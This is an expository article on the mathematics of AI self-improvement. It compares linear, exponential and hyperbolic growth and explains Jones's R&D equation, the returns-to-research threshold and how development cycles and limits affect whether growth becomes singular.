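# Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth in AI capability under self-improvement

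## What linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth mean

The idea that AI systems might speed up their own development dates from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

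The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but the shape of the growth depends on how large each improvement is and how long the next machine takes to build, and the argument fixes neither. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the argument's most crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis" that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails in the way Chalmers suggests it might, a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still better than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If instead every generation gains 10% and takes two years, capability compounds like money in a savings account. If each machine is also twice as fast as its predecessor, so that the next design takes half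 as long, infinitely many generations fit into four years, at least on paper.

Economists have objected to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something AI cannot supply.

### The basic terms

Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what counts. According to a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to run without people or to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that build their own successors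 entirely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term whether AI does a little of the work or all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense is better for comparing growth patterns because it does not assume a particular pattern.

Compute means computing power. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models. Algorithmic efficiency, written as A in most of this literature's equations, measures how little training compute a given result needs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700, so if A was 1 in 2019, it was 700 in 2026. Better training data contributes to such gains, as do better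 algorithms.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a developer keeps the same chips but halves the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute doubles. This is a simplification, since some innovations may reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in big training runs than in small ones.

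Elasticity, a term from economics, is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency improve 1.5% faster, the elasticity is 1.5.

### One equation, several shapes

The simplest model of the feedback has a single quantity whose rate of improvement depends on its own size:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the amount that A gains per unit of time, k sets the overall pace, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly today's level of A helps to produce more of it. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p. The exponent is therefore an elasticity, that of dA/dt with respect to A, and its value depends on how research works, above all on how fast new ideas get harder to find. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that other authors use for the returns to research.)

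To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side and integrate from the starting value A₀. For any p other than 1 this gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

With p = 0 the present level of A makes no difference to progress, and the solution is a straight line, A = A₀ + kt. With p between 0 and 1 it is

A = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

which grows faster than a line but slower than any exponential. An exponent of 0.5 produces growth with the square of time, and 0.9 produces growth with its tenth power. The case p = 1 needs its own integration, and the answer is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt), in which A gains a constant percentage per unit of time.

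Above 1 the behaviour changes in kind. The factor (1−p) is now negative, so the right-hand side of the integrated equation shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a finite time. Since A is a negative power of that shrinking quantity, A goes to infinity:

A = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)), with blow-up at t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

This is hyperbolic growth. The curve is a simple hyperbola only when p = 2, but writers on AI use the name for every p above 1. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that if capability always improves at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it must become infinite by t*. If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, it cannot become infinite in finite time.

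Setting A₀ = k = 1 starts every curve at the same height with the same slope, so that only the exponent differs.

| Exponent | Growth | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | linear | 1.100 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| p = 0.5 | quadratic | 1.103 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| p = 1 | exponential | 1.105 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| p = 1.5 | hyperbolic, blow-up at t = 2 | 1.108 | 4 | 16 | 400 |

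The blow-up date is highly sensitive to the exponent when p is slightly above 1. From the same starting point, growth blows up at t = 10 if p = 1.1 and at t = 100 if p = 1.01. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of p could therefore change the predicted date greatly, or mean there is no blow-up at all.

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular when the growing quantity also reaches infinity at a finite date. Under dA/dt = kA^p, all super-exponential growth is singular, but other equations allow super-exponential growth that is not singular. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call it a "Type I" growth explosion when the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date, and a "Type II" when output becomes infinite in finite time.

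### Telling the patterns apart

The easiest way to tell the three kinds of growth apart is to compare successive doubling times. Under dA/dt = kA^p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. On the linear path in the table, the first three doublings take 1, 2 and 4 units of time, while on the exponential path every doubling takes 0.69. On the path with p = 1.5, the first three take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29, and infinitely many doublings take only 2 units in total, which is when the blow-up occurs. In Chalmers's four-year example, each doubling of machine speed takes half as long as the last, which fits the same rule with p = 2.

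On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical steps stand for equal multiples of A, so the slope of the curve is the percentage growth rate. The curve bends downward when p is below 1, is straight when p is exactly 1 and bends upward when p is above 1. Because taking logarithms also turns an exponential into a straight line, the apparent shape of AI progress depends on the scale that the measurer chooses. Plotting 1/A, as Nielsen does in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018), is a sharper test for simple hyperbolic growth, because the points fall along a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date. When p = 1.5, the quantity to plot is 1/√A, which in the worked example drops from 1 at the start to 0.5 at t = 1 and 0.05 at t = 1.9.

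All these tests need a long record or very clean data. For small t, with A₀ = k = 1, every solution is approximately

A ≈ 1 + t + (p/2)t²

and the exponent appears only in the last term, which is tiny at first. That is why the linear and hyperbolic entries in the table differ by less than 1% at t = 0.1. An error of a few percent in each measurement would hide the difference completely.

*Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) fits an exponential and a singular curve to atmospheric carbon dioxide levels. The two curves fit about equally well for 1850 to 1954, and again for 1959 to 2009, so neither period alone clearly distinguishes them. But the fitted exponential grew at 0.66% a year in the earlier period and 1.6% in the later one, which is evidence against a single exponential, because its growth rate would be constant.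 This evidence is weakened by a difference in data sources, since the early data come from ice cores and the later data from air samples.

Even when growth looks faster than exponential, the date t* at which it would become infinite can be hard to determine. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette had few data points and large fluctuations, and found that many singular curves fitted almost equally well. They therefore fixed t* in advance and plotted the logarithm of the data against the logarithm of the time remaining until t*, which makes a singular power law a straight line.

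A future ceiling is just as hard to detect from early data. The 2021 paper *Sigmoids behaving badly* examined S-shaped curves, which start out exponentially and then level off, and found that early data depend strongly on the growth rate but little on the height of the plateau. In the worked example, adding a ceiling at A = 100 to the exponential lowers its value at t = 1 by less than 2%.

### A one-off speed-up and continuing acceleration

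Progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* ends with an example in which AI assistance changes the path of progress from A(t), which people would follow working alone, to A(10t). Each year then covers ten years of the original path. In the equation, k becomes ten times larger and p stays the same. An exponential that doubled every year would instead double about every five weeks, and that doubling time would then stay constant. On a logarithmic plot, the change would appear as a bend between two straight lines. Ord argues that a decade of progress each year would still bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even without any change in the shape of the curve.

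The growth rate rises while AI is taking over the work, so data from that period alone can easily mislead. Distinguishing continuing acceleration from a one-off gain requires checking whether the rate keeps rising afterwards.

The growth rate can also rise because of outside inputs. A company that buys more chips and hires more staff every year raises k, which can push the growth rate up for a while even when p is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, held fixed. Under that condition, the growth rate must increase with A, which in the simple equation means that p exceeds 1. They also warn that real elasticities change as technology advances, so feedback could pass the threshold for a time and then fall back below it, producing what they call a "growth spurt".

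### What a predicted infinity means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity of this kind to reach infinity. Hüsler and Sornette likewise treat a singularity in an equation as a sign that the system's behaviour will change near the date of the singularity. They compare it to the singularities physicists use to describe a change of state, such as a solid melting.

A model that fails in this way can still describe most of the earlier growth well. On the path with p = 1.5, A reaches 400 at t = 1.9, 40,000 at t = 1.99 and 4 million at t = 1.999. If some ceiling stopped the growth abruptly at 10,000, the equation would have been right until t = 1.98, through more than thirteen doublings. The date t* is best read as the time by which some constraint missing from the equation must have taken over, perhaps a physical limit on computing or the minimum time it takes to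 build a new system.

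## Theory: when research output feeds back into research

The exponent p packs into one number several effects that economists estimate separately. Most models of AI self-improvement therefore start from a fuller equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to explain the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which for Jones meant the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well extra simultaneous effort pays off. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and lose time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find, an effect known as "fishing out". Dividing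 both sides by A makes its role plainer:

growth rate of A = δR^λ A^(−β)

With β = 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given staff can achieve.

Earlier growth models in effect set β to 0, which implies that an economy with twice as many researchers grows twice as fast permanently. Jones found that this prediction did not fit the record of industrialised economies. If β is above 0, long-run growth depends on factors outside the model, such as growth in the population that supplies researchers.

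### What human effort alone can sustain

Suppose the number of researchers never changes. Jones's equation then reduces to the one-variable equation of the previous section, with p = 1−β, and its solution is

A^β = A₀^β + βδR^λ t

In the long run, A grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β. It grows as the square of time if β = 0.5, linearly if β = 1, and as the square root of time if β = 2. No positive value of β gives exponential growth.

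For A to keep growing by a constant percentage, the rise in R^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). Writing g for a growth rate, this requires λg_R = βg_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

Exponential progress needs exponentially growing research effort. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. If r is 2 and effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 20% a year. If effort then stops growing, the percentage growth rate of efficiency starts to fall.

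Computer chips are the standard example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and finds that it has fallen sharply across many industries, products and firms. Chip makers have needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, however, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. Research productivity falls whenever β is above 0, even if r is high.

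### Letting AI do all the research

Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research and that the compute they run on, H, stays fixed. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then

R = HA

and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δH^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the one-variable equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. A larger A means more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but also harder remaining problems, which subtracts β. Growth is hyperbolic when p > 1, which is true exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold and calls the outcomes above and below it "foom" and "fizzle".

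The case λ = 1 is the easiest to follow, because β is then simply 1/r and p = 2 − 1/r. For r below 1 the solution is

A = [A₀^((1−r)/r) + ((1−r)/r) δHt]^(r/(1−r))

so in the long run A grows as t^(r/(1−r)). Linear growth corresponds to r = 0.5, growth with the square of time to r = 2/3, and growth with the ninth power of time to r = 0.9. Exponential growth needs r to be exactly 1. Even a very high r leaves p just under 2, because p reaches 2 only if ideas do not get harder to find at all. With λ below 1 the value of r that gives linear growth changes (it is 1/3 when λ = 0.5), but the threshold for hyperbolic growth stays at 1.

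R = HA assumes that the efficiency of running AI systems rises in step with the efficiency of training them. This matters when interpreting evidence, because a measured gain in training efficiency does not by itself supply more researchers. The model also assumes that thinking is the only input to research. Epoch AI warns that if progress also depends on experiments, and software gains do little to reduce the computing those experiments need, the model overstates the case for hyperbolic growth. Holding compute constant understates the case, since AI companies are likely to keep buying chips.

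Ord points out that the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, more than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more able. He suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective.

### A worked example with papers

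*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. The model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month and runs on a fixed amount of hardware. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

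What happens next depends on how many papers each later doubling takes. If the second takes 6 and the third takes 18, two researchers need 3 months for the second and four researchers need 4.5 months for the third. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, the same workforces finish in 1.5 months and then in about 1.1. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into eight months. In the case between these two, the papers needed also double, from 2 to 4 to 8, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

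Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2.

| Returns to research | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time needed, relative to the last | Growth on fixed compute (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | linear |
| r = 0.63 (2, 6, 18 papers) | 3 times | 1.5 times | about t^1.7 |
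| r = 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | about t^2.3 |
| r = 1 (2, 4, 8 papers) | 2 times | the same | exponential |
| r = 1.7 (2, 3, 4.5 papers) | 1.5 times | 0.75 times | hyperbolic |
| r = 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | hyperbolic |

Forethought also calculates doubling times for two cases, assuming the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r = 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r = 3. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 300 days in the slow case and 73 days in the fast one. In theory, the fast case goes to infinity about a week later.

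The word "fizzle" can mislead here, since a 32-fold gain in three hundred days is hardly stagnation. Eth and Davidson compare it, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, which came from better chips and higher spending as well as from software. The distinguishing feature of r = 0.7 is that the second year brings a much smaller multiple than the first.

With fixed compute, growth is exponential only if r equals exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge, and nothing in the model pushes r towards that value. Eth and Davidson imagine that governments and companies might keep growth roughly exponential by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as many countries tightened and relaxed their rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Steady exponential growth would then reflect policy and would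 be little evidence about the returns to research.

### Do scarce ideas defeat the feedback?

The question of whether the feedback is strong enough predates these models. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI system improves by using its improved abilities to improve itself. He introduced the idea through an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. At k = 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

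Yudkowsky then sketched three positions, using k as a metaphor. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1, because most interesting problems take exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. If w is a million units, the first return is about 13.8, and the second is larger by roughly 0.00001.

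In the "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1. The argument for this is that the world economy has long been full of clever agents reinvesting their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, replacing brains with chips might make the exponential steeper but gives no reason to expect a different kind of growth. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1. The argument for this is that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, so an AI could achieve more by rewriting its own software than human history would suggest. Yudkowsky also thought that human evolution had not needed exponentially more selection to produce large gains in ability, though he admitted that his short version of this argument was "incredibly oversimplified".

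k differs from r because a reactor with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially however large k is. Yudkowsky was mainly posing a problem. He called for return-on-investment curves that people could check against history, and Jones's equation is one candidate.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks the history points firmly towards slowing down. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond that nobody restocks. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

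Thorstad grants that AI systems doing research might cope better than people with the volume of existing knowledge, which is one cause of falling productivity. But he regards fishing out, the depletion of easier discoveries, as a feature of the problems rather than of whoever works on them, so AI systems would face it too. Even a slow decline in productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

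Thorstad makes a related point against Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported the thesis by observing that Alan Turing's modest advantage in ability over an average person allowed him to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and cannot show that the returns would hold up through a long run of improvements.

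Thorstad gives good evidence that β is above 0, but does not show that β is larger than λ, which a slowdown on fixed compute requires. In the fields of drug discovery and wheat breeding, the output does not enlarge the research workforce. Eth and Davidson include diminishing returns in both of their cases, and the outcome depends on whether diminishing returns are stronger or weaker than the growth of the workforce. The difficulty of research and the number of researchers both compound. In the example where successive doublings need 2, 3 and then 4.5 papers, research keeps getting harder forever, and after ten doublings the next one needs about 115 papers. By then there are 1,024 researchers to write them, and they finish in under four days.

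The remaining part of the objection concerns how long r will stay at its current value. An estimate of r from the past few years is local in the way Thorstad criticizes, and r might fall as the easier discoveries run out. Forethought accepts that r must eventually reach 0 at whatever physical limit applies to software on fixed hardware. The disagreement is about how far away that limit is, and Jones's equation with constant exponents cannot settle it.

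Thorstad's second objection concerns what the growing quantity measures. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags far behind computing capacity, hyperbolic growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in capacity. This objection has force against claims about an explosion of intelligence, but less against the efficiency model, where A only has to increase the number of researchers at a given level of ability.

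### Partial automation

So far people have done all the research or none of it. In between, a gain in efficiency still raises research effort, but by less than R = HA implies. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by tracing every route through which A affects its own rate of improvement. They multiply the elasticities along each route and then add up the routes. With outside inputs fixed, acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1:

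(elasticity of dA/dt to A directly) + (elasticity of dA/dt to capability) × (elasticity of capability to A) > 1

In Jones's equation the direct route contributes 1−β. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%, through the greater capability of the AI systems that share the work. The second route then contributes λs, and the condition becomes

(1−β) + λs > 1, or rs > 1

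When people do all the work, s is 0 and the condition fails for any positive β. When AI does all of it on fixed compute, s is 1 and the threshold is again r = 1. If s is 0.5, r has to be above 2.

Acceleration could therefore become self-sustaining before research is fully automated, or fail to do so even afterwards. With r = 3, it could sustain itself once s passed one third, while people were still doing much of the research. With r = 0.7 and s = 1, it would not, even though people were no longer doing any of the research. s could also exceed 1 if developers used efficiency gains to train more capable systems as well as to run more copies, which would lower the required r to below 1. Bottlenecks in the remaining human work or in compute could later reduce s and end the acceleration, leaving only a growth spurt.

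In this condition, capability means only the ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate without a matching acceleration in the broader abilities that matter to the economy, for instance if those abilities depended on scarce data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding up research effort as if every unit were the same. That method implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli keeps Jones's equation but splits research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Better AI technology then shrinks the share of tasks that need people, which he calls capability, and gets more work out of each chip on the tasks that AI can already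 do, which he calls efficiency.

With compute and human staff fixed, progress accelerates only if the efficiency and capability effects are both strong enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks. Each effect has its own return, comparable to r, and the lower of the two determines the outcome. If it is above 1, growth accelerates to a singularity; if it is exactly 1, the growth rate settles to a constant; and if it is below 1, the growth rate declines. An explosion is possible even though AI never takes over all the tasks in this model, because the outcome depends on how fast the human share shrinks.

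Compute can also become part of the feedback. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They also link research sectors, so that progress in one helps another. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the version Cunningham and colleagues derive, the strengths of the software and economic loops must sum to more than 1. A software loop with rs = 0.7 would fall short by itself, but economic loops worth 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

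### Growing inputs and self-sustaining loops

Companies have not held compute fixed, so it is worth asking what the model predicts if H grows exponentially for outside reasons, with AI doing all the research. The growth rate of A is now

g_A = δH^λ A^(λ−β)

With r below 1, the growth of H pushes this rate up and the growth of A pulls it down. It settles where the two cancel:

g_A = [r/(1−r)] g_H

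Progress is then exponential for any r between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, efficiency grows at the same rate as compute, and with r = 0.8 it grows four times as fast. If the purchases stop, growth is no longer exponential, and with r = 0.5 and λ = 1, A grows linearly.

When r is exactly 1, the level of A no longer lowers its growth rate, which rises with H^λ. A therefore grows super-exponentially but stays finite at every date. When r is above 1, A becomes infinite in finite time, as it does with fixed compute, but sooner.

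The table shows what each pattern requires when AI does all the research and λ = 1. Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by research effort.

| Path of A | Compute | Efficiency growth: successive doubling times | Research productivity each time A doubles | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | fixed | double each time | falls to a quarter | r = 0.5 |
| Linear | growing exponentially | double each time | falls by a larger factor each time | r keeps falling towards 0 |
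| Exponential | fixed | constant | falls to exactly half | r = 1 |
| Exponential | growing exponentially | constant, set by the growth of compute | falls to less than half | any constant r between 0 and 1 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | growing exponentially | shrink, but never add up to a finite total | falls to exactly half | r = 1 |
| Hyperbolic | fixed | shrink by a constant factor | stays above half | r above 1 |
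| Singular | growing exponentially | shrink faster than on fixed compute | stays above half | r above 1 |

Exponential progress is therefore not evidence of a self-sustaining loop when its inputs are also growing exponentially. If AI were already doing all the research, steady exponential progress alongside steadily growing compute would suggest that r was below 1. While people do most of the research, the same pattern is consistent with any value of r, since g_A = r g_R.

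In a field where people do the research and efficiency doubles every year, r is 0.5 if research effort has been doubling every six months, and 3 if it has been doubling every three years. A chart of efficiency alone would look the same in both cases. But if AI took over the research on fixed compute, with λ = 1, efficiency growth would slow to linear in the first case and accelerate toward infinity in finite time in the second.

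## Theory: development cycles and upper limits

The models so far assume that the rate of improvement is a fixed power of A and that every gain feeds back into research immediately. Ord argues that both simplifications make infinity look easier to reach than it is. He shows that super-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time under the power law, but not in every model with feedback.

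### Super-exponential growth that stays finite

Replace the power of A with any positive function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

The percentage growth rate is now f(A)/A, and growth is super-exponential if that ratio rises without limit. To find out whether A also becomes infinite, add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), integrated from A₀ to infinity

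If this integral converges, its value is the blow-up date, and if it diverges, A is finite at every date. Ord calls convergence the "blow-up condition", and Jafari and colleagues use the same test under an older name, the Osgood integral. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1, the familiar power-law threshold.

Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is

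A = A₀^(e^t)

This is doubly exponential growth, so A remains finite at every t. Starting from A₀ = 2.718, A is about 15 at t = 1, 1,600 at t = 2, 530 million at t = 3 and 5 × 10²³ at t = 4.

Growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) found by trial and error that dA/dt = A(1 + log A) gives a double exponential, while dA/dt = A(1 + log A)² makes A infinite at t = 1. The equation dA/dt = A log A log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which is still finite.

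Ord thinks A log A could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. He later discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had defended the same equation on the same grounds, partly because Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that fishing out or stepping on toes could easily push growth out of this narrow zone, so the counterexample alone only slightly weakens the power-law model. The time that feedback takes is a more serious problem for the model.

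### Feedback that arrives in cycles

An improved AI system cannot help to build its successor until its developers have trained, tested and deployed it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares the cycle to audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 metres apart, which gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. Steps that short can be ignored, but a cycle of AI development can last months or years.

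Suppose that each cycle takes a fixed time and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A runs

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

and the next value is about ten trillion. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time counted in cycles, reaches infinity at t = 1, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. However large the steps become, only finitely many of them fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A therefore never becomes infinite at a finite date.

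Doubling times that keep shrinking by a constant factor imply a blow-up in the power-law model, but not here. If each cycle in the example lasts six months, the average doubling time in successive cycles is 6, 3.8, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.6 months. By the end, the average doubling time is halving with every cycle, but each cycle also contains twice as many doublings as the one before, so it still takes six months.

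Singular growth therefore depends on the cycles getting shorter. Ord proves that when A grows in steps, it becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total (the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps)
- A eventually passes every finite level (the "boundlessness condition")

Cycles lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Cycles lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the total is finite, A can become infinite within that time even if each cycle adds only 1. If the total is infinite, A cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds.

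The theorem classifies growth by its eventual behaviour, which can have little to do with its speed. Two of Ord's examples, both starting from A = 1, show that growth without a singularity can be the more explosive kind in practice. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This growth has no singularity, yet after four cycles, at about t = 2.1, A has more than 600 digits. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. A is only 3.1 after four cycles, and the singularity comes a little after t = 100.

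### How short the cycles could become

Ord illustrates shrinking cycles with a simplified version of a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers. As in Chalmers's four-year example, the first doubling of speed takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the next 6 months and so on, so speed becomes infinite at year 4.

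Solomonoff's own equations also include a fixed annual budget, which buys more machine researchers as computing prices fall. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years when only the human computer science community is at work, and every two years once machines have doubled the size of that community. If one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting prices, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget they reach it after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.51. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he expected growth of at least a hundredfold before then.

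The simplified series assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Correcting this changes little if the returns to research stay near 5, as the long record of chip density suggests. With λ = 1, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the blow-up would move from year 4 to year 4.7. Manufacturing is a much bigger obstacle. In the original series, the tenth doubling takes a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes, which has to include designing, making and installing the new chips.

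Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) models knowledge as growing at a rate set by the world's computing power. Knowledge grows exponentially if computing power is proportional to it, but becomes infinite in finite time if computing power is proportional to its square. The square could arise if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

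The same contrast appears when machines come in generations. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the cycles shrink too slowly for their total time to be finite. If it is n² times as fast and the first cycle takes two years, infinitely many cycles take 3.3 years in total. Ord credits Moravec with finding the threshold between these cases, a speed-up of roughly n × log n × log(log n) and so on. For the total time to be finite, machine speed must grow without limit, though it need not grow exponentially from one generation to the next.

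Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades to develop, and a better method for a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But a loop that changes only the scaffold would soon run out of improvements.

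However, long training runs need not fix the length of the development cycle. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that developers can use a doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. By its rough estimate, the pace of software progress would double after every five doublings of efficiency if retraining took no time. With retraining, it would take six, because one doubling would be used only to shorten training. Progress would still accelerate, but about 20% more slowly.

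The delay matters more if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In a simple simulation, Forethought starts with an AI system that took 100 days to train and then automates all the research. Software efficiency becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days, this happens after 10 months with retraining.

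This calculation assumes that training can be split among ever more chips working in parallel. If developers kept using one efficiency doubling in six to speed up training, cutting a 100-day run to one day would take about 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain in efficiency. Forethought therefore gives a good reason to expect shorter cycles, but not to expect them to shrink without limit.

### How a delay slows amplification

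Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into an equation for research capability. A small improvement in AI raises later research productivity, but some of the benefit is lost in testing, training and deployment. Meanwhile, the remaining research has become harder. Burtsev compares these effects in a "recursive reproduction number":

R_AI = (strength of feedback × share that survives) / (rate at which research gets harder)

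If R_AI is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the effect shrinks with each cycle. When AI does all the research in Jones's equation and none of the improvement is lost between cycles, R_AI equals λ/β, the returns to research, r.

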